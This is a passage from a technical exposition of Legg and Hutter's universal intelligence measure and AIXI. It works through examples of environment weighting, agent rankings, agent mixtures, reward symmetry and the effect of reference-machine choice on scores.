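The weights can't add up to more than 1 because the programs are prefix-free, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. This limit is known as Kraft's inequality. Suppose the only programs are 0, 10, 110 and 111. Half of all endless sequences of coin tosses start with 0, a quarter with 10, an eighth with 110 and an eighth with 111. No sequence can start with two of these programs, so the shares don't overlap, and here they add up to exactly 1. On a real reference machine the total is smaller, partly because only the shortest program for each environment counts.

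Since no value exceeds 1 either, Υ always lies between 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter point out that no agent can score exactly 0 or 1. One environment in the class, which they call heaven, gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so every agent scores more than 0. Another, hell, never gives reward, so every agent scores less than 1.

Other weights would also keep the total finite. Leike and Hutter call any set of weights a universal prior if it gives every environment a positive weight and the weights add up to at most 1. The standard choice is 2^(−K), which depends on the reference machine because K does.

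### One environment that contains all the others

Averaging all the environments with these weights gives a single environment, the universal mixture ξ. If the agent takes certain actions, the probability that ξ responds with certain perceptions is the weighted sum of the probabilities in all the separate environments. Leike and Hutter define universal intelligence as the agent's value in this mixture:

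Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ) = V(π, ξ)

The two expressions are equal because an expected reward is a sum of rewards multiplied by their probabilities. We get the same result whether we average the probabilities first and then calculate the expected reward, or calculate the expected reward in each environment and then average.

The mixture works like choosing an environment at random without telling the agent which one, where environments with shorter programs are more likely to be chosen. Suppose there are three environments, each lasting two cycles. Environment A has a weight of 1/2 and gives a reward of 1/2 each time the agent goes up. B has a weight of 1/4 and gives a reward of 1/2 each time the agent goes down. C has a weight of 1/4 and never gives a reward. An agent that tries up, and switches to down if up gives no reward, gets a total reward of 1 in A, 1/2 in B and 0 in C. Its score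 is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 0 = 5/8.

In the mixture, the same agent's first move is rewarded with probability 1/2, which contributes 1/4 to its expected reward. If the move is rewarded, the lottery must have picked A, so going up again is rewarded too, which contributes another 1/4. If the move isn't rewarded, B and C are equally likely, so going down is rewarded with probability 1/2. This contributes 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, and the total is again 5/8.

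An agent scores high on Υ by learning about which environment it is in and acting on what it has learned while still uncertain which one it is. The larger class of environments has the advantage that, with the standard weights, its mixture is lower semicomputable and so belongs to the class, whereas the mixture of all computable environments is not computable.

Alexander proves that no single deterministic environment can measure general intelligence, because for any agent there is another that ignores everything it perceives, repeats the first agent's actions from memory and earns the same total. The mixture is also a single environment, but it avoids this problem because the same actions can get different responses. In the example with three environments, an agent that always plays up and then down scores 3/8. The best fixed sequence, up twice, scores 1/2, and the agent that responds to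 what it finds scores 5/8.

### Complexity is not difficulty

K(μ) measures an environment's complexity, which is different from its difficulty. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a very complex environment that has many intricate connections between actions and observations but always gives the maximum reward, whatever the agent does. The agent can succeed even if it has no idea what it will observe next. Since an agent that does nothing earns as much as any other, the environment raises every score by the same amount and doesn't affect the ranking.

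Legg and Hutter suggest that a problem is difficult if its simplest good solution is complex. By that standard, a difficult environment must also be complex. One good solution is always to simulate the environment, try every plan and choose the best. A program for this needs only the environment's program, a planning routine of fixed length and a few bits specifying how close to perfect the result should be. An environment with a short program therefore has a good solution that is not much longer. That solution may take an extremely long time to run, but Υ does not account for the amount of computation used.

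Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity because Occam's razor applies to an agent's explanations of its environment, not to how hard it is to earn rewards there. If the weights followed difficulty, agents would no longer score higher for using the razor correctly.

Hibbard questions giving more weight to environments with shorter programs. He accepts that shorter programs are better when an agent is looking for the simplest explanation of what it has seen. But in Υ the programs are used to test the agent, and longer programs pose harder problems, so he thinks they should arguably count for more.

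### How much the simplest environments count

As Hibbard points out, the weights fall so quickly that a finite number of environments always determines nearly all of the score. Suppose we want to know an agent's score to within 0.001. Because the weights add up to at most 1, we can go through the environments in any order until the remaining weights total less than 0.001. No value exceeds 1, so the remaining environments contribute less than 0.001 to the score.

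Alexander considers this a bias. He says that almost all environments have a complexity of more than 100 bits, but that those of 100 bits or fewer almost completely determine an agent's score. The next table shows how quickly the weights shrink as complexity grows. Its last column assumes that one agent leads by 0.01 in a single 10-bit environment, and gives the number of other environments a rival would need to win by the largest possible margin, 1 to 0, to make up for it.

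| Complexity | Weight of one environment | Wins needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | about 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| 20 bits | about 1 in 1,000,000 | 11 |
| 100 bits | about 8 × 10⁻³¹ | about 10²⁵ |

A tiny advantage in a trivial game can therefore outweigh mastery of a vast number of complicated tasks. Hibbard adds that lucky actions in the first few cycles of a simple environment may count for more than good decisions in a very difficult one.

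Some concentration is unavoidable, as Hibbard acknowledges, because if infinitely many environments share a finite total weight, their weights must shrink towards zero. Legg and Hutter at least have a reason for concentrating weight where they do, since favouring simple explanations is part of what they mean by intelligence. Hibbard also mentions that short programs turn up more often than long ones in random strings of bits, which is another reason to favour them if we want to weight environments by how likely they are to occur.

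Alexander's figure of 100 bits is also less secure than Hibbard's general result. The cut-off depends on the reference machine, and many complex environments can together have a lot of weight. Suppose an environment rewards the agent for entering the right 100-bit password. If the rest of its program takes 20 bits, its complexity is about 120 bits and its weight about 2⁻¹²⁰. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible passwords, so these environments have a combined weight of about 2⁻²⁰, as much as a single 20-bit environment. An agent that knows only one password gains almost nothing from it. But if the environments confirm each correct digit, an agent that can use these hints to work out any password gains about as much as it would from mastering a 20-bit environment.

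Under these weights, specialised knowledge therefore counts for much less than skills that work in many complex environments. This fits the aim of measuring general ability, but it is less satisfactory for human abilities such as speaking a particular language or practising law, which take years to learn and depend on the details of one complicated environment.

Hibbard's finite model avoids the problem by limiting the number of states an environment can have. The lower limit stops a handful of tiny environments from dominating the score, and the upper limit keeps the number of environments finite, so that larger machines can even have more weight than smaller ones. To avoid the result that gives all agents the same score, he proposes generating the environments from programs of limited minimum and maximum length in an ordinary programming language. Someone has to choose the limits and the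 language, and each choice gives a different measure. Legg and Hutter had rejected the discount factor γ for the same reason.

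## How the measure orders agents, from random behaviour to AIXI

A measure of intelligence should put simple agents in a sensible order. Legg and Hutter checked this on a series of agents, from one that acts at random to AIXI. There is a proof that AIXI ranks highest, but their arguments for the rest of the order are informal.

### From random actions to planning ahead

The agent at the bottom chooses all its actions at random. It scores above zero because some environments give high rewards whatever the agent does, but it can't exploit even the simplest regularity. Legg and Hutter therefore expect it to score lower than any agent that isn't trying to do badly.

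Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, also gets a very low score. Its value is very high in the chess environment, but that environment has a small weight, and Deep Blue does badly elsewhere because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter remark that if the rules changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

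The next agent is a very basic learner that keeps a table of observations and actions, with statistics on the rewards that followed. When it sees a familiar observation, it takes the action with the best expected next reward 90% of the time and a random action 10% of the time. Legg and Hutter argue that this agent does better than the random agent in almost every environment. They also place it above Deep Blue, which misses trivial regularities in some of the simplest environments. They do not compare Deep Blue with the random agent.

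The table learner can't master the alternation game, where the reward depends on whether the latest action differs from the one before. A learner with a two-step memory can, because its table covers the last two actions, observations and rewards. Legg and Hutter reason that this agent can adapt to every regularity the simpler learner can, and to others, so it should generally score higher.

Both learners still do badly on the playground slide because they consider only the next reward. The last of the simple agents adds up its estimates of the next two rewards, assuming that it will choose its second action to maximize the second. It can therefore work out that giving up one small reward to climb leads to a larger one for sliding. Agents with longer memories and longer plans would be more capable still. Legg and Hutter concede, though, that it is usually hard to establish which of two complex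 agents has the higher score.

### Where the informal arguments fall short

Even simple agents are hard to order. Suppose the table learner has come to prefer resting at the bottom of the slide. It then climbs only when it acts at random, and half of its random actions are climbs, so it climbs one time in twenty and earns far less than random play, as calculated earlier. The two-step planner, if its estimates are right from the start, climbs 19 times in 20 and gets 0.162, close to the 0.167 of an agent that always climbs. The planner therefore belongs above the other two here, but the table learner should rank below the random agent instead of above it.

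A longer memory can also be a handicap, because a bigger table takes longer to fill. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 0.1 for going up in each of the first ten cycles and nothing afterwards. The simple learner has two actions to compare, while the learner with the two-step memory has at least four pairs of actions and may still be trying them out when the rewards stop.

An agent that scores higher than another in almost every environment can still rank below it, because a few of the simplest environments can outweigh all the others. Legg and Hutter's argument for the table learner therefore depends on its weighted total, and their only support is the intuition that simple environments have structure the learner can use. That intuition is reasonable, and the slide game is only one counterexample.

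No one could prove that each agent does at least as well as the one below it in every environment. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Early work on AIXI counted Pareto optimality among the agent's merits, but Leike and Hutter proved that every deterministic policy has this property in the class of all computable environments. Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, extends the proof to policies that act randomly.

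If a rival does better than an agent in one environment, the two must choose different actions after some history. The proof constructs another environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever after the agent's usual choice and 0 forever after any other. The rival does worse there. The random agent is also Pareto optimal, so AIXI does worse than random play in some environments. Any ranking of agents therefore depends on how much weight each environment is given.

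### AIXI and the highest score

AIXI is a policy that maximises expected reward in the universal mixture ξ, which averages all the environments by their weights. In symbols, it is a policy π for which V(π, ξ) is as large as possible. Before each action, AIXI goes through three steps:

1. It multiplies the weight of each environment, 2^(−K(μ)), by the probability that μ would have produced the perceptions so far in response to the actions so far. Environments that predicted the history badly lose influence, and those that ruled it out drop to zero.
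2. It considers every possible plan, including how it would respond to each thing that might happen, and calculates the expected future reward of each plan with the updated weights.
3. It takes the first action of the best plan. If several actions are equally good, it may take any of them, so more than one policy counts as AIXI.

The earlier example with three environments is small enough to work through by hand. Environment A has weight 1/2 and rewards the action "up", B has weight 1/4 and rewards "down", and C has weight 1/4 and never gives a reward. The agent acts twice, and each reward is 1/2.

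The best plan that starts with up is worth 5/8, as before, and switches to down only if up earns nothing. If the agent starts with down, it has a 1/4 chance of getting a reward. That reward would identify B and lead to a total of 1. If the agent gets no reward, A is twice as likely as C, and going up next has an expected reward of 1/3. Starting with down is therefore worth 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2. An agent that worked like AIXI would start with up, because 5/8 is more than 1/2.

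AIXI has the highest score by definition, because an agent's universal intelligence equals V(π, ξ) and AIXI is a policy that maximises V(π, ξ). This holds only if the measure and AIXI use the same weights. Some choices of reference machine make AIXI perform very badly.

The argument also assumes that a best policy exists. One always exists in Leike and Hutter's discounted version, but is not guaranteed in the 2007 version, because that version admits environments like the button game. Legg and Hutter nevertheless write the highest score as a maximum that AIXI attains. No program can carry out AIXI's calculation exactly, so AIXI is only a theoretical standard.

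### Why AIXI may never find the best policy

The highest average score doesn't guarantee success in each environment, even in the long run. Legg and Hutter made too strong a claim in 2007 when they wrote, citing a theorem from Hutter's book, that AIXI converges to optimal performance in any environment where a general agent can do so at all. They concluded from this that agents with very high universal intelligence are extremely powerful and general.

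A policy is asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if, in every environment in the class, its expected future reward converges to that of the best policy from the same point. Laurent Orseau showed in papers from 2010 and 2013 that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. Leike's thesis gives a proof that starts from an environment with two actions, staying and exploring.

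Staying gives a reward of 1/2 in every cycle. Exploring gives a reward of 0 for a long time before the agent can choose again. The delay grows with the agent's age, so an agent that explores in cycle t has a value of at most 1/t from then on. Exploring is always a mistake in this environment, but AIXI isn't given that information.

Suppose AIXI kept exploring now and then forever. Its estimate of how well its policy will do converges to the truth, so at the times when it explores, that estimate would fall towards 0. But this environment is deterministic and consistent with everything AIXI has observed, so its weight in AIXI's calculation never drops below the initial weight w. AIXI could therefore expect at least w × 1/2 by staying, which keeps its estimate for the best plan from falling towards 0 and contradicts the assumption. So AIXI must eventually stop exploring for good.

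Now take a second environment that is identical up to that point, but in which exploring afterwards leads to a reward of 1 in every cycle. AIXI has seen the same history, so it makes the same decision to stay. It gets 1/2 per cycle forever when it could have had 1. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". AIXI keeps its current strategy because it expects that looking for a better one would lose more reward than it would gain.

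The theorem in Hutter's book is true, but Leike's thesis calls it a source of great confusion because it isn't explicit about which policy produces the history. If some other policy explores enough, AIXI can learn from the resulting history and then act almost optimally. The theorem doesn't guarantee that AIXI will explore enough on its own.

AIXI does succeed in a narrower class of environments, called ergodic Markov decision processes, if its horizon keeps growing. These environments have finitely many states, and the agent can always get from any state to any other, so it can recover from any mistake. As the horizon grows, exploring the whole environment takes up a smaller and smaller share of the horizon, so the agent has time to explore.

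A general agent can do better in the full class by using Thompson sampling. It picks an environment at random according to the updated weights, follows the best policy for that environment until its horizon runs out, and then picks again. Leike's thesis proves that the expected gap between this agent and the best policy shrinks to zero in every environment of the class. No agent, including this one, can score higher than AIXI on Υ.

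An example adapted from the thesis shows how both can be true. A machine has 101 levers. The first always gives a reward of 0.99, one of the other hundred always gives 1, and the rest give nothing. The agent doesn't know which lever gives 1, and all hundred are equally likely. With γ = 0.95, the agent with the highest expected value pulls the first lever forever and gets 0.99. Thompson sampling tries about half of the hundred levers on average before it finds the best one. Even if it needs only one pull to test each lever, its expected value is about 0.20. It ends up with the better policy, but by then it has missed most of the discounted reward.

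Υ therefore favours agents that start earning reward early, given what they could reasonably expect at the outset, and does not measure how well they perform after unlimited experience. This follows from defining Υ by total expected reward, but it weakens the conclusion that Legg and Hutter drew from the old theorem.

### Which scores agents can have

In the example with three environments, a deterministic policy consists of three choices: the first action, the second action after a reward, and the second action after no reward. There are eight such policies, and we can work out the score of each.

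| First action | After a reward | After no reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| up | up | down | 5/8 |
| up | up | up | 1/2 |
| down | down | up | 1/2 |
| up | down | down | 3/8 |
| down | up | up | 3/8 |
| up | down | up | 1/4 |
| down | down | down | 1/4 |
| down | up | down | 1/8 |

These policies leave gaps between their scores, but an agent that chooses between policies at random can fill them. Suppose that before it starts, it chooses the best policy with probability p and the worst one otherwise. Its score is then 1/8 + p/2, so it scores 0.3 when p = 0.35. Leike's thesis uses the same construction for the full measure. An agent that follows AIXI with probability p, and a policy that minimises reward otherwise, can have any score from the lowest to the highest, depending on p.

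No computable policy reaches either extreme, but computable policies come arbitrarily close to every score in between, so their scores are dense in the range. The proof again uses a look-up table of a policy's first cycles, this time with the action probabilities rounded slightly so that a program can handle them exactly. Because there are only countably many programs, most of the exact scores in the range still belong to no computable policy.

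Deterministic policies can leave large gaps in the full measure too. Suppose 0.999 of the total weight goes to an environment where one first action leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever. Every deterministic policy then scores above 0.999 or below 0.001. Leike and Hutter gave this example in a paper that considered only deterministic policies, and concluded that scores are not generally dense. An agent that tosses a coin for its first action scores about one half, which is why the thesis could reach the opposite conclusion for agents in general.

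These results don't show how common each kind of agent is. Fractions and irrational numbers are both dense among the real numbers, but there are vastly more irrational numbers. Similarly, there are computable policies near the top and bottom of the range, but their density doesn't determine what share of policies is highly intelligent.

If we treat the eight policies in the table as equally likely, one in eight gets the highest score. A different weighting, such as one that favours policies with short programs, could give a different share. The full space contains infinitely many policies, so we can't calculate a share there by counting and need a prior over agents. Legg and Hutter's formula includes a prior only over environments.

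### Mixing agents

An agent that draws lots once and sticks to the result is easy to program, because it can store the outcome in memory. But in Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent is only a rule that gives action probabilities for each history, and the history doesn't include the lottery result. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023) shows how to write the agent as such a rule. Sortition, the practice of choosing office-holders by lot, inspired the work.

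Suppose the lottery picks agent πᵢ with probability wᵢ. Write Pᵢ(h) for the probability that πᵢ would take all the actions in the history h, given the perceptions in h. The mixture then takes the action a with probability

(w₁P₁(ha) + w₂P₂(ha) + ...) / (w₁P₁(h) + w₂P₂(h) + ...)

where ha is the history h followed by the action a. If none of the agents could have produced the history, the formula would divide by zero, so the mixture chooses all actions with equal probability.

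The formula weights each agent by the probability, given the past actions, that the lottery picked it. Suppose one agent goes up with probability 0.9 in every cycle, another does so with probability 0.1, and each starts with a weight of one half. The mixture goes up in the first cycle with probability 0.5. If it does, the probability that the lottery picked the first agent rises to 0.9, so the mixture goes up again with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

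Choosing a new agent in every cycle, rather than once at the start, would give a different result. In the alternation game, an agent that always goes up and an agent that always goes down both get 0. A mixture of the two also gets 0, because it follows whichever agent is chosen at the start. Choosing again in every cycle would amount to random play, which gets 1/8.

The mixture's score is the weighted average of its members' scores:

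Υ(mixture) = w₁Υ(π₁) + w₂Υ(π₂) + ...

This holds because, when we multiply the mixture's action probabilities along a history, the top of each fraction cancels the bottom of the next. That leaves w₁P₁(h) + w₂P₂(h) + ..., the weighted average of the members' own probabilities. Expected reward then averages in the same way, as it did when the environments were combined into ξ, and so does the sum over all environments. An equally weighted mixture of the best and worst policies in the table scores 3/8, halfway between 5/8 and 1/8.

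Alexander and colleagues conclude that mixing agents cannot produce unexpected weaknesses or strengths, which is true of their lottery but not of teamwork in general. Two agents that shared information or took turns could do much better than either alone, as taking turns helps in the alternation game.

### What mixtures reveal about the space of agents

Agents can be treated like points in space because they can be mixed. A set of points is convex if it contains every point on the line between any two of its members. Similarly, a set of agents can be called convex if it contains every mixture of its members. The agents that score above 0.5 form a convex set, because a mixture's score is an average of its members' scores, and an average of numbers above 0.5 is also above 0.5.

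Alexander and colleagues use this idea to determine when rewards can single out a kind of agent. They call a set of agents separable if there is an environment in which all its members do better than all other agents, or all do worse. They prove that a set is separable exactly when it meets two conditions:

- There is an environment in which no member has the same expected reward as any non-member.
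- Mixing members always gives a member, and mixing non-members always gives a non-member.

Deterministic agents fail the second condition. An agent that always goes up and one that always goes down are both deterministic, but a mixture of them chooses its first action at random. The theorem therefore rules out any environment that gives every deterministic agent more reward than every agent that acts randomly.

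Alexander and colleagues also use the averaging rule to prove that any agent at a strict local maximum or minimum of the score must be deterministic in every history it can reach. They define the distance between two agents as the largest difference between their action probabilities after any history. A strict local maximum is an agent that scores higher than every other agent within some small distance of it, apart from those that differ from it only after histories that could never occur. A strict local minimum is defined the same way, with a lower score instead of a higher one.

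The proof shifts the probability of a random choice slightly in both directions. Suppose an agent chooses up with probability 0.6 in one situation, and down otherwise. Two other agents choose up with probability 0.59 and 0.61 in that situation and behave identically to the first everywhere else. The first agent's score is the average of theirs, so they can't both score lower or both score higher than it does. The first agent is therefore neither a strict peak nor a strict valley.

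Alexander and colleagues infer that engineers gain nothing by giving agents true random number generators, such as expensive ones based on quantum mechanics. This inference is sound for agents that can use their entire history, but it can fail for agents with limited memory. In the alternation game, an agent that can't remember its last action gets 0 if it always makes the same choice, but 1/8 if it tosses a coin. A better deterministic policy exists, but the agent can't follow it without remembering its last action.

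### When rewards can be negative

So far every reward has been at least 0, which makes every score positive. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, allow rewards between −1 and 1, so that environments can also punish. The total reward may then not converge, as in an environment that alternates between 1 and −1 forever. They therefore restrict the class to computable environments in which every agent has a well-defined expected total between −1 and 1.

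Each agent then has a dual, which treats every reward as a punishment of the same size, and vice versa. Each environment also has a dual, in which all rewards have the opposite sign. If an agent's expected total reward is 0.3 in some environment, its dual's is −0.3 in the dual environment.

Whether this symmetry carries over to the scores depends on the weights. Alexander and Hutter call a reference machine symmetric if every computable environment has the same Kolmogorov complexity as its dual. With such a machine, an agent and its dual always have opposite scores:

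Υ(dual of π) = −Υ(π)

Each environment in which the agent does well then has an equally weighted dual in which the agent's dual does equally badly. Suppose there are only two environments, each with weight 1/2. In the first, up earns 1/4 and down earns −1/4, and in the second the signs are reversed. An agent that starts with up and switches only after a punishment gets a total of 1/2 after two cycles in the first environment and 0 in the second, so it scores 1/4. Its dual also starts with up but switches only after a reward. It gets 0 in the first environment and −1/2 in the second, so it scores −1/4.

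Alexander and Hutter show how to turn any reference machine into a symmetric one by adding a bit to the start of each program. The bit determines whether the machine runs the program as written or with rewards reversed. Their method requires histories to be written in binary so that no code is the ending of another.

An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual, so its score must equal minus itself and is therefore 0. This applies to the random agent and to an agent that always takes the same action. It also applies to Deep Blue, which chooses its moves based on the board position, not a reward signal. For each environment that rewards winning at chess, another with the same weight punishes it. Deep Blue therefore gets the same score as the random agent, a comparison Legg and Hutter did not make.

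This suits a measure of general learning, since an agent that ignores feedback can't learn its task. But it also takes the measure further from the ordinary meaning of intelligence, because a machine gets no credit for brilliant chess unless it responds to rewards. For the version without punishments, Leike and Hutter mention a similar option, a symmetric prior that gives the random agent a score of 1/2.

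Alexander and colleagues later used mixtures to show that the symmetry follows from the weaker-looking condition that any agent which is its own dual scores 0. An equal mixture of any agent and its dual is its own dual, so it scores 0. The mixture's score is also the average of the two agents' scores, so each must be the negative of the other.

Alexander and Hutter expect some readers to object to negative intelligence. They reply that if intelligence is the ability to collect rewards across many environments, then an agent that collects punishments should have a negative score. But an agent's dual is as ingenious at finding punishments as the agent is at finding rewards, and many people would call both intelligent. They therefore also consider using the absolute value of the score, which treats the two alike.

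### Scoring an agent by how few others do as well

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, has proposed a measure that does include a prior over agents. It scores a policy by how small a share of policies does at least as well. Someone first has to choose a goal, a prior over environments to determine how well each policy can expect to do, and a prior over policies. The score is then

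−log₂(share of policies that do at least as well)

where the prior over policies determines the share. If 1 in 1,024 policies does at least as well, the score is 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. Halving the share adds one bit. The worst policy scores 0, since all policies do at least as well as it does.

With equal weights for the eight policies in the table, the best policy's share is 1/8, which gives it 3 bits. Three policies score at least 1/2 on Υ, so the two that score exactly 1/2 each get log₂(8/3), or about 1.4 bits. Doubling all the rewards would double the Υ scores but leave the bit scores unchanged, because they depend only on the order of the policies.

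Kosoy's score depends heavily on the prior over policies. If the prior gave half its weight to the best policy in the table and divided the rest among the other seven, the best policy would score 1 bit instead of 3, although it would act exactly as before. The share always includes the policy itself, so a policy with a weight of 2⁻ᵏ can never score more than k bits. If shorter programs have larger weights, a very effective policy with a short program may therefore score lower than a less effective one in a different setting where good policies are rarer. Kosoy's score measures how unusual a level of performance is under the chosen prior, while Υ measures expected reward.

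## How the choice of reference machine changes the ranking

An environment's weight depends on the length of its shortest program, and that length depends on the machine that runs the program. An environment that takes a few bits to describe on one universal Turing machine may take hundreds on another. Legg and Hutter's formula works with any universal machine, so someone has to choose one before any agent has a score.

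### From extra bits to a constant factor

The standard defence of Kolmogorov complexity is the invariance theorem. Let U and V be two universal machines. Because U can imitate V, there is a program for U, called an interpreter, that reads any program for V and runs it. Putting the interpreter in front of V's shortest program for an object x gives a program for U that produces x, so

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

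where c is the length of the interpreter in bits. The same c works for every object. V can imitate U in the same way with an interpreter of d bits, so the two complexities never differ by more than the larger of c and d.

An extra 200 bits hardly matter to a string with a complexity of a million bits. The choice of machine also matters little for prediction. Leike and Hutter explain that the number of mistakes Solomonoff induction makes on a computable sequence of 0s and 1s has a limit that depends on the sequence's complexity. Changing the machine changes that limit by a fixed amount, which is negligible over an endless sequence.

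Υ weights each environment by 2^(−K), where K is the environment's complexity, so changing K by a constant number of bits changes the weight by a constant factor. Ten extra bits divide the weight by 1,024, and nothing in the sum grows large enough to make that factor unimportant.

A much smaller change can reverse a ranking. Suppose two agents have the same two buttons, which mean up and down in the alternation game and climb and rest in the slide game. One agent always presses the first button, which earns 1/6 in the slide game but nothing in the alternation game. The other presses buttons at random, which earns 9/80 in the slide game and 1/8 in the alternation game. The table shows what the two games contribute to each agent's score on two different machines.

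| Agent | Alternation 3 bits, slide 5 bits | Alternation 5 bits, slide 3 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0191 | 0.0180 |
| Always climbs | 0.0052 | 0.0208 |

On the first machine, for example, the random agent scores 1/8 × 1/8 + 1/32 × 9/80 = 0.0191. If the two agents do equally well in all other environments, changing the length of each game's shortest program by two bits is enough to put the climber ahead.

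The invariance theorem limits how much scores can change between machines. If switching machines shrinks no environment's weight by more than a factor of 2^c, it shrinks no agent's score by more than that either. If the same holds with 2^d for switching back, an agent that leads another by a factor of more than 2^(c+d) on one machine must also lead on the other. But with two 10-bit interpreters, that factor is about a million. Suppose the environment that always gives full reward has a 15-bit program. Every agent then scores at least 2⁻¹⁵, or about 0.00003, and no agent scores more than 1, so no lead can be that large, and the theorem doesn't determine which of any two agents ranks higher on the other machine.

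### Machines built around one environment

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller shows how drastic the effect can be. If s is the record of a million coin tosses, a program made of random bits prints s on an ordinary machine with a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). But the machine can be altered so that the program 0 prints s, while any program that starts with 1 runs the rest of its bits on the ordinary machine. The altered machine is still universal, since it can run any of the ordinary machine's programs with one extra bit in front, but it prints s with a probability of more than one half.

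Hibbard had used the same trick against Υ in 2008. He builds a machine on which the one-bit program 1 computes some chosen environment. Any ordinary program must have n + 1 zeros in front of it, and with fewer zeros the machine never halts. The chosen environment has a weight of 1/2, and all the others together have at most 2^(−n−1), which is less than 0.001 for n = 9. An agent's score is then almost exactly half its value in the chosen environment. If that environment gives a reward of 1 for winning at chess, Deep Blue scores nearly one half, close to the maximum, while a flexible learner that hasn't mastered chess scores almost nothing, which reverses Legg and Hutter's order.

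Hibbard concluded that the reference machine must be constrained, because otherwise the measure can be biased towards any environment. He describes an environment that contains a table of the actions a particular AIXI would take in its first n cycles, and that gives no reward for those actions while rewarding some other agent. If the reference machine is biased towards this environment, the other agent can outscore that AIXI, whose own prior comes from a different machine.

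The earlier proof that every policy is Pareto optimal provides a similar environment for any two agents that ever act differently. On a machine that gives this environment enough weight, one agent ranks above the other, and swapping the environment's rewards of 1 and 0 reverses the order. So no ranking of two different agents holds on every universal machine. AIXI ranks highest on every machine only because AIXI itself changes with the machine.

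Researchers usually avoid choosing a reference machine by proving only what is true for every universal machine, a practice described in *Realism about the external world* (2026). *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* follows this practice in a theorem about how closely an agent resembles its environment. The approach can't work for a ranking of agents, because the ranking changes with the machine.

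### A machine on which every agent scores the same

Leike and Hutter's 2015 paper goes further than Hibbard's, with machines that disrupt AIXI itself. Their "indifference prior" applies to an agent that maximizes reward over only its first m cycles. Every program on their machine starts with a string of m bits, followed by an ordinary program. If the agent has two possible actions, the machine swaps them in each cycle where the string has a 1, and passes the resulting action to the ordinary program.

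With two cycles, the possible strings are 00, 01, 10 and 11. If the agent goes up twice, the ordinary program receives up-up under 00, up-down under 01, down-up under 10 and down-down under 11. If the agent goes up and then down, the program receives the same four sequences in a different order. The four versions are equally long and have equal weight, so the agent can expect the same reward either way. Reacting to observations doesn't help, because their probabilities don't depend on what the agent does. Every policy gets the same score, so every policy is an AIXI.

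Hibbard considered building such a machine but saw an obstacle in how Υ counts programs. It includes only the shortest program for each environment, so programs that behave identically count once. Leike and Hutter avoid this by using the other standard definition of a universal mixture, which sums the weights of all programs. Their construction also nearly works for an agent that lives forever and discounts its rewards. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, swapping actions in the first 90 cycles leaves all agents' scores within 0.01 of each other.

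Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural. It has no programs of m bits or fewer, and a longer lifetime would require a new machine. They point out that such a machine also undermines short-run prediction. If every program is longer than m bits, the limit on the number of mistakes is larger than m, so it guarantees nothing about the first m predictions.

### A machine that keeps AIXI to one policy

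The "dogmatic prior" makes AIXI follow a policy chosen in advance. Any computable deterministic policy will do, such as always resting. Call it π. Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that behaves exactly like the universal mixture ξ while the agent follows π. As soon as the agent does anything else, ν gives a reward of 0 forever. They then form a new mixture

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

where ε is a small positive number. This is still a universal mixture, because every environment keeps a positive weight through ξ.

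Suppose AIXI uses ξ′ with ε = 0.01 and has followed π so far. Both parts of the mixture have made identical predictions, so AIXI's observations have not changed their probabilities, which are still 1/1.01, or about 0.990, for ν and 0.0099 for ξ. If AIXI continues with π, both parts predict the same future reward, say 0.3. If it does anything else, ν predicts 0 and ξ predicts at most 1, so AIXI expects at most 0.0099 and therefore continues with π.

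The same reasoning applies in every later cycle, as long as ξ predicts a reward above ε for following π. Once the predicted reward falls below ε, AIXI has little to lose and may try something else. Until then, it can't discover its mistake, because it would have to deviate from π to see that nothing terrible happens.

Leike and Hutter describe an agent that predicts bits and gets a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. If π gets only every third bit right, a dogmatic AIXI averages a reward of 1/3, while random guessing averages 1/2. An AIXI that chooses between levers may also pull the same poor lever forever, as long as that lever's average reward is above zero.

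This proof requires ξ to be in the class of environments, which is true for Leike and Hutter's larger class but not for the 2007 class of computable environments. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, removes this requirement by giving every environment its own punishing copy and moving most of the environment's weight to the copy. A copy never gives more reward than the original, so it also stays within the 2007 limit on total reward, and the comparison between staying and leaving works for the 2007 class too.

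The thesis also describes a reference machine that leaves AIXItl with no programs to run. AIXItl is Hutter's computable approximation to AIXI, and it uses only programs it can prove never overstate their future reward. The new machine runs every program as usual but also searches for a contradiction in arithmetic, and it would output an impossibly high value if it found one. If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds and no program's output changes. But by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so AIXItl can't prove that any program avoids overstating its reward.

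### How much of the ranking is subjective

With a small enough ε, a dogmatic AIXI gets almost the same reward as π in every environment. To show this, Leike and Hutter choose a number of cycles k large enough that all later rewards together have almost no weight after discounting. Only finitely many histories are possible in k cycles, and the expected reward under ξ for following π is positive after each of them. They set ε below the smallest of these expected rewards. AIXI then copies π for k cycles, and its later actions have little effect on its total discounted reward.

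Any computable policy π, even one that does nothing, can therefore score as close as one likes to the maximum. When the measure uses ξ′, AIXI has the highest score and π scores nearly the same. This is partly because the maximum is lower, since π scores only about half as much under ξ′ as under ξ. But a different mixture can raise π's score almost to 1. If 0.999 of the weight goes to an environment that gives full reward for as long as the agent follows π, and the rest goes to ξ, then π scores at least 0.999.

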